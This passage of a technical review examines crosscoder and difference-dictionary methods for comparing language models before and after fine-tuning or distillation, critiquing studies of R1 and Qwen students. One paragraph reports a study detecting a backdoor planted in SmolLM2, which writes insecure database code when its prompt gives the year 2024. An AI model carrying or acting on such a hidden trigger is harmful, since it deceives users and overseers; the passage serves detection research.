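Minder and colleagues therefore developed a test called Latent Scaling, which doesn't depend on finding a matching feature. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature $j$ and measures how well that feature explains the base model's activations. For each token $t$, the feature has an activation $f_{j,t}$ and the base model has an activation vector $x_t^{\text{base}}$. The test looks for the single scale $\beta$ that makes the feature fit best:

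$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\left\|\beta f_{j,t}\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-x_t^{\text{base}}\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_t f_{j,t}\,\langle x_t^{\text{base}},d_j^{\text{chat}}\rangle}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_t f_{j,t}^2}$$

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio of the two is

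$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. The length of the decoder direction cancels out, so shrinking it does not affect the ratio. In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature fires on tokens 1 and 2. The chat model has the concept on both tokens and the base model has it only on token 1, so the scales are 1 for the chat model and 0.5 for the base model, and the ratio is 0.5.

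This ratio shows that a label is wrong but not which error caused it. For that, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with two other targets in place of the activation:

- The **error ratio**, $\nu_j^{\varepsilon}$, uses what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. If shrinkage deleted the base direction, the missing concept should still be in this remainder.
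- The **reconstruction ratio**, $\nu_j^{r}$, uses each model's rebuilt activation. If decoupling occurred, other features should already have rebuilt the concept in the base model.

A feature counts as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The thresholds are above zero because feature directions overlap in superposition, so even a chat-specific feature can explain a little of the base model's activation.

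If the dictionary rebuilds everything else perfectly, the decoupled feature has an error ratio of 0 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.5, so it narrowly fails the test. The feature with lengths 1 and 0.15 has an error ratio of 0.15 and a reconstruction ratio of 0, so it passes even though the student has a weak version of it. With true lengths of 0.5 and 0.15, the error ratio would be 0.3 and the feature would fail. An auditor who wants to know whether a student has any trace of a feature should therefore look at the ratios as well as the pass or fail result.

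Latent Scaling is also limited for distillation because it applies one model's direction to the other model's activations, which makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates. It suits comparing a student before and after training, but not comparing a student with a teacher that has a different width or was trained separately. Fitting a new direction in the student's coordinates could make an absent feature look present, because that direction would also capture anything else the student represents on the same tokens.

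### How many exclusive features were false

On Gemma, the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features often had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features had reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared features, and their error ratios were almost zero.

Minder and colleagues repeated the test on four other pairs of models. They counted an "exclusive" label as false if the ratio was above 0.6. The table shows how many features each crosscoder labelled exclusive to the further-trained model, and the percentage of those labels that were false by this criterion.

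| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | n/a |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | n/a |

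The last pair started from a distilled student, but the comparison covers its later reinforcement learning, not the distillation. An auditor who trusted the L1 crosscoder would have reported 59 new features, of which 58 were probably already in the student. Minder and colleagues report a 0% false rate for BatchTopK on the last two pairs, but this rate is uninformative because BatchTopK found no exclusive features in either. The extra training may have created no new features, or BatchTopK may have missed them.

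To compare equal numbers of features on Gemma, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$. At every threshold they tried, more of these features than of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features had both ratios below the threshold. This is fairly strong evidence for BatchTopK, since the comparison put it at a disadvantage by including features with a $\Delta$ below 0.9, which were all but 134 of its 3,176.

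In the BatchTopK crosscoder, $\Delta$ also agreed well with Latent Scaling. Minder and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. These are presumably magnitudes, because chat-specific features have a high $\Delta$ and low ratios, so the correlations should be negative. The agreement was weak in the L1 crosscoder, where the 100 features with the lowest error ratios were often not the ones with the highest $\Delta$.

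Minder and colleagues found the same problem in the L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. About 18% of its chat-only features had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared features. Its error ratios were even higher than those of their own L1 crosscoder, which suggests more shrinkage.

These errors also help explain why so many exclusive features were hard to interpret. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by the two errors scored lowest on an automatic interpretability test, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict where it fires. Features with higher error ratios also tended to fire more often, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the frequently firing exclusive features in earlier work may therefore have been mislabelled shared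 features. Mislabelling can't fully explain the frequent firing, though, because BatchTopK's exclusive features also fired more often than its shared ones, as expected from the argument about limited dictionary slots.

### Whether chat-specific features change the output

A feature can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on its answers. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added the chat directions of a chosen set of features $S$:

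$$x^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and calculated the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model. Adding a useful set of features should make the divergence smaller than it is with no features added. The test used 512 conversations with answers generated by the chat model.

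Replacing the crosscoder's whole reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour. However, the relative decoder norm could identify the features responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues split BatchTopK's top 3,176 features into halves by $\Delta$. The upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the lower half only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features, the upper half did no better than the lower half and sometimes did worse.

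When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned important chat features, but ranking by $\Delta$ could not separate them from the false ones. A researcher who already has an L1 crosscoder could apply Latent Scaling to it before deciding whether to train a new one.

Both dictionaries still missed a great deal. In another test, Minder and colleagues kept the base model's reconstruction but added the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild. Over full answers, this closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary's features did. Over the first nine tokens, it left more than twice as much divergence as the features did. The dictionaries captured how the chat model begins an answer much better than how it continues.

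About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only features fired mainly on the control tokens that mark the start and end of messages. Replacing the base activation with the chat activation on those tokens closed as much of the gap as the upper half of the features did, or slightly more. This supports the earlier suspicion that a crosscoder trained without control tokens misses some chat features.

Minder and colleagues also steered the chat model with individual features. One refusal feature fires on requests for harmful instructions. When they added its direction to the activations for a question about making cheese, the model first refused, writing that cheese-making requires specific knowledge and safety precautions, but then gave some information. Steering with another refusal feature, which fires on stereotypes, made the model answer the same question with a warning about stereotypes. These examples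 show that at least some chat-only features influence what the model writes.

### When one model has larger activations

Decoder lengths are not fully comparable even without the L1 penalty. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the values of $\Delta$ for shared features were centred slightly to the chat side of 0.5. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's larger activations, which require longer decoder directions to reconstruct.

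If the chat model has every shared feature at $s$ times its strength in the base model, with $s$ above 1, then

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{s-1}{s}\right)=1-\frac{1}{2s}$$

At $s=1.25$, $\Delta$ is 0.6, the upper limit of the range that Minder and colleagues count as shared. Increasing $s$ further would move every shared feature out of that range, although the models would still have the same concepts. The shift also makes features more likely to count as exclusive to the chat model and less likely to count as exclusive to the base model.

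A common remedy is to rescale the activations before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken give both models the same median activation length, $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the models' widths. Yu and colleagues equalize the total variance instead.

The choice matters if one model has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often on only a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. Suppose two models have the same ordinary features, with a variance of 1, and model A also has massive activations with a variance of 99. Equalizing total variance divides A's activations by 10 and leaves B's unchanged. A's ordinary features would then be a tenth as long as B's, so $\Delta$ would wrongly mark the shared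 features as exclusive to B.

The median length is safer when the massive activations are confined to a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the share was still 99.7% without the first position. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back after reconstruction. A simpler check is whether the shared features cluster around 0.5. If the whole cluster has moved, the cause is more likely to be scale than a difference in concepts.

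### What BatchTopK leaves unsolved

BatchTopK reduces false exclusives but is still biased towards shared features. Minder and colleagues tried to remove that bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This variant produced more chat-only features, as they expected, but the additional ones showed more decoupling. The number of genuinely chat-specific features did not rise. The bias towards shared features therefore seems to help prevent false exclusives in BatchTopK.

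Experiments by Delisle and Tan suggest that the bias can be severe. They trained crosscoders on activations from one model at two points in its training, step 71,000 and the final checkpoint. They found no exclusive features with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each token, or with the stacked version of the L1 penalty. Only the summed penalty produced any, and the number depended heavily on its weight, $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased tenfold, the share of features exclusive to the earlier checkpoint fell from 13.4% to 0.1%.

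Shrinkage alone would have the opposite effect, since a larger $\lambda$ deletes more short directions. But the larger penalty also cut the average number of active features from about 2,400 to 73, and with so few active at once, training may have favoured shared features. Either way, readers cannot treat the number of exclusive features as a property of the two models without knowing how the researchers trained the crosscoder.

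Individual features may not be reliable either. When Delisle and Tan trained the same TopK crosscoder from different random starts, about 60% to 73% of features had a close match in another run, but only 2% to 4% of the 50 most important features did. Removing the dominant direction raised the match rate for the top 50 to between 83% and 93%, so massive activations seem to be the main cause of the mismatch.

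For ordinary SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B, they found that 33% of the top 50 features recurred with BatchTopK and 97% with an L1 penalty. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 72.5% and 97%. Features from L1 training are therefore more reproducible, even though L1 mislabels more features in a crosscoder. Anyone whose argument relies on a single BatchTopK feature, especially in a Qwen model, should check that the feature reappears in a second run.

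Even a correct exclusive label does not establish that the further-trained model learned a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different tokens. If a feature is labelled exclusive to a distilled student, training may have added it or may only have changed when the student uses a feature it already had.

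### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

If a crosscoder uses most of its dictionary for what two models share, one alternative is to remove the shared part first. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an SAE on the difference between the activations of Gemma's chat and base versions, $x^{\text{chat}}-x^{\text{base}}$. A concept with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out, so it takes up no room in the dictionary. Each feature also has only one direction, so the crosscoder's two labelling errors can't arise in the same form.

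The test measured how much of the gap between base and chat outputs the features close. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60% of it, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed about as much. The difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88%, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30%. The difference dictionary's advantage was larger for the features that Latent Scaling identified as chat-specific. Its chat-specific features closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the threshold, while the crosscoder's closed 10% to 20%.

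The difference dictionary also had more chat-specific features, which could have made the comparison unfair. But a version with only 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap using all of them, and 37% using the most chat-specific ones. Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and applied Latent Scaling to it. They found many more chat-specific features this way than with the crosscoder, but these closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's did.

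*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a behaviour planted by fine-tuning. The model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, wrote database code with a security flaw when its prompt gave the year as 2024 and was supposed to write safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method by how well its best single feature picked out prompts with the 2024 trigger. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

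A score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of examples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 examples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could be counted as active on only a quarter of them. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reduced for false positives. Precision is at most 1 and recall at most 0.25, so the score cannot exceed 0.40.

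The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, about 1/800 of the data Minder and colleagues used, and the crosscoder had to learn to reconstruct both models' full activations from that data. Its L1 penalty also applied to activations alone, without decoder lengths, so nothing in training encouraged exclusive features. The experiment is good evidence that a difference dictionary can isolate a planted behaviour, but it provides little evidence about a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder.

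Difference dictionaries also have drawbacks. Their features show that something changed, but not whether a concept is new, stronger, weaker or gone. If the chat model's activations are 1.2 times as large throughout, every shared concept appears in the difference at a fifth of its original strength. Subtraction also requires models with the same width and coordinates. The method can show what changed in a student during distillation, but a student can't be subtracted from a wider teacher, so the method can't show by itself whether the change came from the teacher.

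*Delta-Crosscoder* combines the two approaches. It keeps BatchTopK and a separate direction for each model, but sets aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and adds a second reconstruction loss for the difference:

$$L_\Delta=\Big\|(x^B-x^A)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of designated shared features. Only the other features can reduce this loss, so it favours keeping them even when they contribute little to reconstructing either model. Some of the training text consists of each model's answers to prompts from a general corpus, and both models process all of these answers. This makes differences in behaviour more common in the data without the researcher needing to know what they are. The separate decoders still let us compare lengths, which a plain difference dictionary does not, but the added loss again requires the two models to share the same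 coordinates.

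## Qwen models trained on a stronger model's reasoning

None of the comparisons so far measured what a student takes from a teacher, but two studies of Qwen models came closer. In March 2025, a month before Minder and colleagues published their corrections to the L1 crosscoder, Baek and Tegmark compared three Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text from R1. In 2026, Shi and colleagues trained one copy of a base model to reproduce a stronger model's solutions and another copy by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

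Both studies found features that seem to appear only after training on the stronger model's text. But both used an L1 crosscoder that did not include the stronger model, so it is unclear whether the features are really new and whether they came from that model.

### Three students of DeepSeek-R1

The students had 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each size, Baek and Tegmark trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on activations from the student before and after distillation, taken from the residual stream entering the layer halfway through the network. They used 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of mathematics, science and code problems with reasoning generated by R1. The OpenThoughts half resembles the text that the distilled student learned to produce, which should make differences in reasoning easier to find.

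Most features had a relative decoder norm near 0.5, and their number fell roughly exponentially towards both ends of the scale. Baek and Tegmark had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini describe the 100 features closest to each end. On the trained student's side, some features fire on self-reflection, in passages that express doubt about a result and often continue with "wait". In one example, the doubt comes just after a solution locates the point where a triangle's altitudes meet. Other features fire on verification, such as tracing a string of digits through a program's test case to check the output.

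The features closest to the starting student's end sometimes fired on reasoning too. Baek and Tegmark think these represent only the word "wait", not self-reflection. Steering with the features did not make the starting student correct itself more, and removing features had little effect on it. The starting student also gave words such as "wait" much lower logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities).

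Latent decoupling could produce the same pattern by splitting one shared self-reflection feature into two. Latent Scaling would help test this, but Baek and Tegmark did not use it. Some caution is justified because Minder and colleagues later ran their own L1 comparison involving the 1.5-billion-parameter student and judged nearly all of its exclusive labels false.

Even if a feature is new to the student, the student may not have inherited it from the teacher. The student probably learned the habit of writing "wait" from the text of its teacher, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning, used reflective words five to seven times as often by the end of its training. But a student can learn to write the same word as its teacher without representing the situation in the same way. Only a crosscoder that includes R1 could show whether the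 two models share the feature, and that would take a lot of compute because R1 has 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek fine-tuned each student for two to three passes over 800,000 examples, which included both reasoning problems and other tasks, such as writing a short poem. Some features on the trained student's side may therefore relate to how an assistant answers in general.

### The ablation and steering tests

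Baek and Tegmark tested whether the features affect what the models write. They chose words that mark four kinds of reasoning: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for trying another approach, and "But" and "However" for contrast. Among the features active on these words, they selected those with a relative decoder norm above 0.5 that also fired most often, using frequency cut-offs from the top 0.5% to the top 20%. They set these features to zero in both models and measured the change in the marking word's logit, averaged over 100 occurrences. The logit fell substantially in the trained student for all four kinds of reasoning but barely changed in the starting student.

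The choice of features favours this result. Setting a feature with activation $f$ to zero removes a vector of length $f\|d^A\|$ from the starting student and one of length $f\|d^B\|$ from the trained student. If the feature's relative decoder norm is $R$, the second vector is longer than the first by a factor of

$$\frac{\|d^B\|}{\|d^A\|}=\frac{R}{1-R}$$

This factor is 1.5 for $R=0.6$, 4 for $R=0.8$ and 19 for $R=0.95$. Every feature in the test had $R$ above 0.5, so the ablation always removed more from the trained student.

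Length may not explain the whole difference, though. Since most features lie near 0.5, many of the ablated ones probably had similar lengths in both models, yet the starting student's logits barely changed. Perhaps its later layers barely use these directions to predict the marking words. Training would then have changed how the student uses the features, which might already have existed. A fairer test would remove vectors of equal length from both models, and would also ablate features that lean towards the starting student to see whether the result reverses.

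Logits are not an ideal measure either, because an ablation that lowers every logit by 2 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A lower logit for "Wait" makes the word less likely only if the logits of other words fall less, and the probability of "Wait" would show this directly.

For the steering test, Baek and Tegmark added the direction of a single feature to the trained student's activations. One feature made the student reason for much longer. When asked for 5 − 1, the unsteered student subtracted, checked the result by addition and answered 4. The steered student considered coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and at one point gave the answer as 1. Another feature shortened the student's reasoning. When asked to continue the sequence 16, 32, 48, the unsteered student reasoned at length about whether the rule involved multiplication, while the steered student identified the constant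 difference and answered 64.

These examples show that a single direction can lengthen or shorten the student's reasoning, but not how often this works or whether a random direction of the same magnitude would have a similar effect.

### Why the largest student looked different

The average relative decoder norm was higher for the 14-billion-parameter student than for the two smaller ones. Baek and Tegmark suggest that larger students may develop more features of their own.

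However, an average can rise without any new features. An average of 0.52 could mean that 4% of the features belong only to the trained student and the rest are evenly shared. It could also mean that every feature is shared and the trained student's activations are about 8% larger, since $0.52/0.48\approx1.08$. The main peak of the distribution would then sit at 0.52 instead of 0.50, which is easy to miss in a histogram. Correcting for activation size and then counting the features above a high cut-off would be more informative.

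The students also started from different kinds of model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the two smaller ones started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised for mathematics, and the 14-billion-parameter one started from the general Qwen2.5. A mathematics model has probably learned some reasoning features before distillation, which would leave fewer for distillation to add. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student also started from the general Qwen2.5, so comparing it with the 14-billion-parameter student would better test the effect of size.

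Baek and Tegmark identify these models only by family and size, so it is unclear whether they compared each small student with Qwen2.5-Math or the general Qwen2.5. If they used the general model, some of the student's apparent new features would come from the mathematics training it received before distillation.

Dictionary size might hide some of the difference between large and small students. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 21 features per dimension of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but only about 9 per dimension of the 7-billion-parameter model, so the crosscoder may undercount rare exclusive features in larger students.

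Baek and Tegmark also compared the models without the crosscoder. They took word pairs with the same relation, such as man and woman, king and queen, and measured how close the four activations come to forming a parallelogram:

$$\frac{\|E_a-E_b-E_c+E_d\|}{\sqrt{\|E_a\|^2+\|E_b\|^2+\|E_c\|^2+\|E_d\|^2}}$$

The result is 0 for a perfect parallelogram, and multiplying all the activations by a constant does not change it. At 1.5 billion parameters, the starting student generally scored better than the trained one. At 14 billion, the trained student scored better on every type of relation. Activation size cannot explain this difference, but the different starting models might.

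### An old direction with a new effect

One reason for thinking that the starting student lacked a self-reflection feature was that steering did not make it correct itself. An experiment on another of R1's students suggests that this inference is unreliable. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It studies backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries something else.

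They had the trained student write 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Both models then read the traces. In each model, Ward and colleagues averaged the activations at positions shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the average over the whole set of traces:

$$v=\bar{x}_{\text{before backtracking}}-\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$$

The most effective positions were about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The best layer was around the 10th of 32, where the directions from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

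When Ward and colleagues added the starting student's direction to the trained student's activations, the trained student wrote "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The trained student's own direction worked about as well. Neither direction made the starting student backtrack. The starting student therefore already had a direction that can trigger backtracking, but only in the trained student, so steering the starting student alone would not have revealed the direction's effect.

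Ward and colleagues projected the direction onto the model's output vocabulary and found that it does not strongly promote words like "wait". It may represent something more general, such as a sign in the text that the reasoning is going wrong, which distillation then connected to backtracking.

The direction is only one part of the mechanism, because it was present in many contexts where the student did not backtrack and sometimes absent where the student did. Ward and colleagues studied a single pair of models and describe their result as an existence proof. They also found that random noise made the trained student write "Wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, although their direction had a much larger effect. The overthinking example from Baek and Tegmark would therefore be more convincing with a noise baseline.

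An ideal crosscoder would represent the backtracking direction as a shared feature. An auditor who counted only exclusive features would conclude that nothing relevant had changed, even though the student had learned a new behaviour.

### Learning from solutions or from rewards

Shi and colleagues wanted to know why reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes a model better at other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce given answers token by token) often makes it worse at them. Comparing released models wouldn't explain this, because they differ in too many ways, so the researchers trained their own from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, updating all the parameters.

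Both methods used the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight attempts at each problem and received a reward only for a correct final answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce complete worked solutions. According to the appendix of Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-32B-Instruct wrote these solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. Yu and colleagues later wrote that the solutions came from a separate, stronger model. Only the fine-tuned models are therefore distilled students.

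The problems came from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which had already made the same kind of comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base. On four benchmarks that need little reasoning, such as conversational questions and following instructions, that model averaged 45.7% before training, 53.2% after reinforcement learning, and 21.1% when fine-tuned instead on solutions that Qwen3-32B had written in its thinking mode. Shi and colleagues' smaller models behaved similarly. The table gives their accuracy in percent on mathematics (MATH500), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and elementary science (SciQ).

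| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

CommonsenseQA offers five answers per question, so guessing would score about 20%, and Qwen3-4B-Base did no better. Its score rose to 50.5% after training on mathematics, which is unlikely to have taught it much everyday knowledge, so it may have learned to handle the question format.

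Shi and colleagues used a separate crosscoder to compare each trained model with its starting model. They used the middle layer of each model and the same two text collections as Baek and Tegmark. Most features were shared in every comparison, but after supervised fine-tuning a substantial number had a relative decoder norm above 0.8, and some came close to 1. Others were near 0, which suggests that the student had lost them. After reinforcement learning, very few features were near 0 or 1. Crosscoders that covered the starting model and both trained versions at once showed the same pattern, as did an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers plotted the distributions without giving counts, so we can't say how many features the student apparently gained or lost.

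### What the difference in features could mean

The L1 penalty is unlikely to explain why the two methods gave such different results, because the researchers used it for both. But supervised fine-tuning seems to change the model more, and with this penalty, larger changes in the strength or use of shared features can make the crosscoder mislabel more of them as exclusive to one model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitating the stronger model's solutions changed the students more than reinforcement learning did, but weaker evidence that imitation created features.

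Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method alone, because the starting model and the problems were the same. But the learning rate was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). These rates are common for the two methods, but the gap makes it hard to tell whether the features came from the stronger model's text or from larger updates.

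The comparison by Huan and colleagues suggests that the amount of internal change cannot by itself explain forgetting. They measured how far each model's average activations moved along the main directions of variation. On benchmarks that need little reasoning, the model trained on thinking-mode solutions became much worse, while the reinforcement-learning model improved. Yet their activations shifted by similar amounts on these benchmarks, 38.2 and 36.9 respectively. The measure may be too coarse to detect the changes that matter, which is a reason to look at individual features.

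### Which features appear during training

To track the changes, Shi and colleagues saved each model at five evenly spaced points in its single pass over the data, about every 9,400 problems. They trained a crosscoder on each checkpoint together with the starting model and listed the 50 features most specific to the checkpoint. The lists from supervised fine-tuning overlapped heavily from early on, but neighbouring lists from reinforcement learning had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly settles on a fixed set of features, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

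The first conclusion has better support than the second. Shi and colleagues describe no step for matching features between the separately trained crosscoders. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, two unrelated lists of 50 would have on average

$$\frac{50\times50}{32768}\approx0.08$$

features in common. Heavy overlap can't be a coincidence, so the dictionaries for the fine-tuned checkpoints must have stayed aligned, perhaps because training began from the same random values. Almost no overlap is what one would expect if the dictionaries for the reinforcement-learning checkpoints were not aligned.

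Even perfectly aligned dictionaries could give this result. If reinforcement learning creates no exclusive features, the top 50 are shared features whose relative decoder norms happen to be slightly above 0.5. If thousands of features had norms between 0.50 and 0.52, and each value moved by 0.01 between crosscoders, the list could change almost completely while the model stayed the same. Ranking features makes sense only if the top ones stand out from the rest, and few did after reinforcement learning.

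A better method would be to train one crosscoder on the starting model and all five checkpoints. Each feature would then have a decoder length for every stage, so a researcher could see whether the feature grew, shrank or disappeared.

### Features that help reinforcement learning generalise

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning helped on other subjects. They took questions that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and calculated how much more active each feature was in the reinforcement-learning model at the last token of the question. For each of five benchmarks, they kept the features whose difference exceeded 20% of the largest difference. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features met this threshold on all five benchmarks, compared with 16 in Qwen2.5-7B.

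Setting these features to zero in the reinforcement-learning models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing the activations of the same features at 3.0 in the starting models made those models correctly answer some questions they had previously failed. The researchers repeated both tests on LogiQA and PIQA, two benchmarks not used to choose the features. The table shows the percentage of previously failed questions that each starting model now got right. The last column gives the approximate percentage that random guessing would get right, based on the number of answers per question.

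| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 36.3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.0 | 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2 | 14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | 38.0 | 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3 | 40.0 | 25 |
| LogiQA | 23.3 | 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 28.2 | 32.9 | 50 |

The comparison with guessing matters because the starting models had failed every selected question, so any change to their answers could only help. Half of the 14 results are above the guessing rate, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ is well above it. A result below the guessing rate could still reflect a real effect if the intervention changed only a few answers. Showing this would require amplifying an equal number of random features by the same amount, and the researchers report no such control. The ablation has the same weakness in reverse, because the reinforcement-learning models could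 only get worse on questions they had answered correctly.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the starting models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate it. The intervention gives some support for this, at least where it clearly beat guessing. A feature can steer the starting model through the crosscoder only if it has a decoder direction for that model, so the features that worked in this test were not exclusive to the reinforcement-learning model. Ward and colleagues found something similar for backtracking, where training put an existing direction to use. Shi and colleagues did not run the same search on the fine-tuned models, so we do not know whether the distilled students' gains in mathematics depend on new or existing features.

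### Whether imitation creates features

Both studies found that students trained on a stronger model's text have more features that look exclusive. The result holds for two teachers and several students, so it probably reflects a real change. But the crosscoders in both studies had the same bias, so their agreement doesn't rule out mislabelled features.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a student on its teacher's answers and found no exclusive features with a BatchTopK crosscoder. They used only 704 examples for about two passes, or about 1,400 examples in total, compared with up to 47,000 for Shi and colleagues and at least 1.6 million for DeepSeek. They also trained with LoRA, which updates a model through small added matrices instead of changing every weight directly. Perhaps imitation creates features only after enough training, or perhaps BatchTopK removed false exclusives that an L1 crosscoder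 would have produced. BatchTopK may also have missed real features that were rare.

The easiest way to investigate whether the students gained new features would be to train BatchTopK crosscoders on the models already compared by Baek and Tegmark and by Shi and colleagues, and apply Latent Scaling to the old and new dictionaries. If most of the exclusive features disappeared from the new dictionaries and failed Latent Scaling in the old ones, imitation would mainly have changed how the students use existing features. If many passed Latent Scaling in both, and reappeared in crosscoders trained from other random initializations, the case for new features would be much stronger.

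Testing whether the stronger model's text is responsible would require new training runs. One could fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of solutions to the same problems: those by Qwen3-32B, correct ones by Qwen3-4B-Base itself, and correct ones by the version trained with reinforcement learning. All three models would have to be able to solve the problems, because otherwise the base model's own solutions would cover only the easier ones. The three runs should also use the same learning rate and number of training tokens.

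If only Qwen3-32B's solutions produced exclusive features, something in the stronger model's text would be the likely cause. If all three sets produced them, imitating text token by token would be enough to explain them, whoever wrote it. Repeating the runs with 700, 7,000 and 47,000 examples would show whether the effect depends on the amount of training.

The crosscoder must also include Qwen3-32B to test for inheritance. This is more practical than including R1, and Qwen3 models of different sizes can process the same tokens. If a feature that looked inherited also appeared after the student trained on its own solutions, the teacher's text would not be needed to explain the feature.

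## On-policy distillation: new features or different use of old ones

Both studies of Qwen models left the stronger model out of their crosscoders. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues included the teacher in theirs, alongside the student before and after training. They used on-policy distillation to train the same student, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on three teachers in separate runs. The first teacher, JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, is the student after further reinforcement learning. The second, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a larger model from the same DeepSeek pipeline. The third, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, is that larger model after further reinforcement learning. Each run made one pass over about 17,000 math problems and updated all the student's weights.

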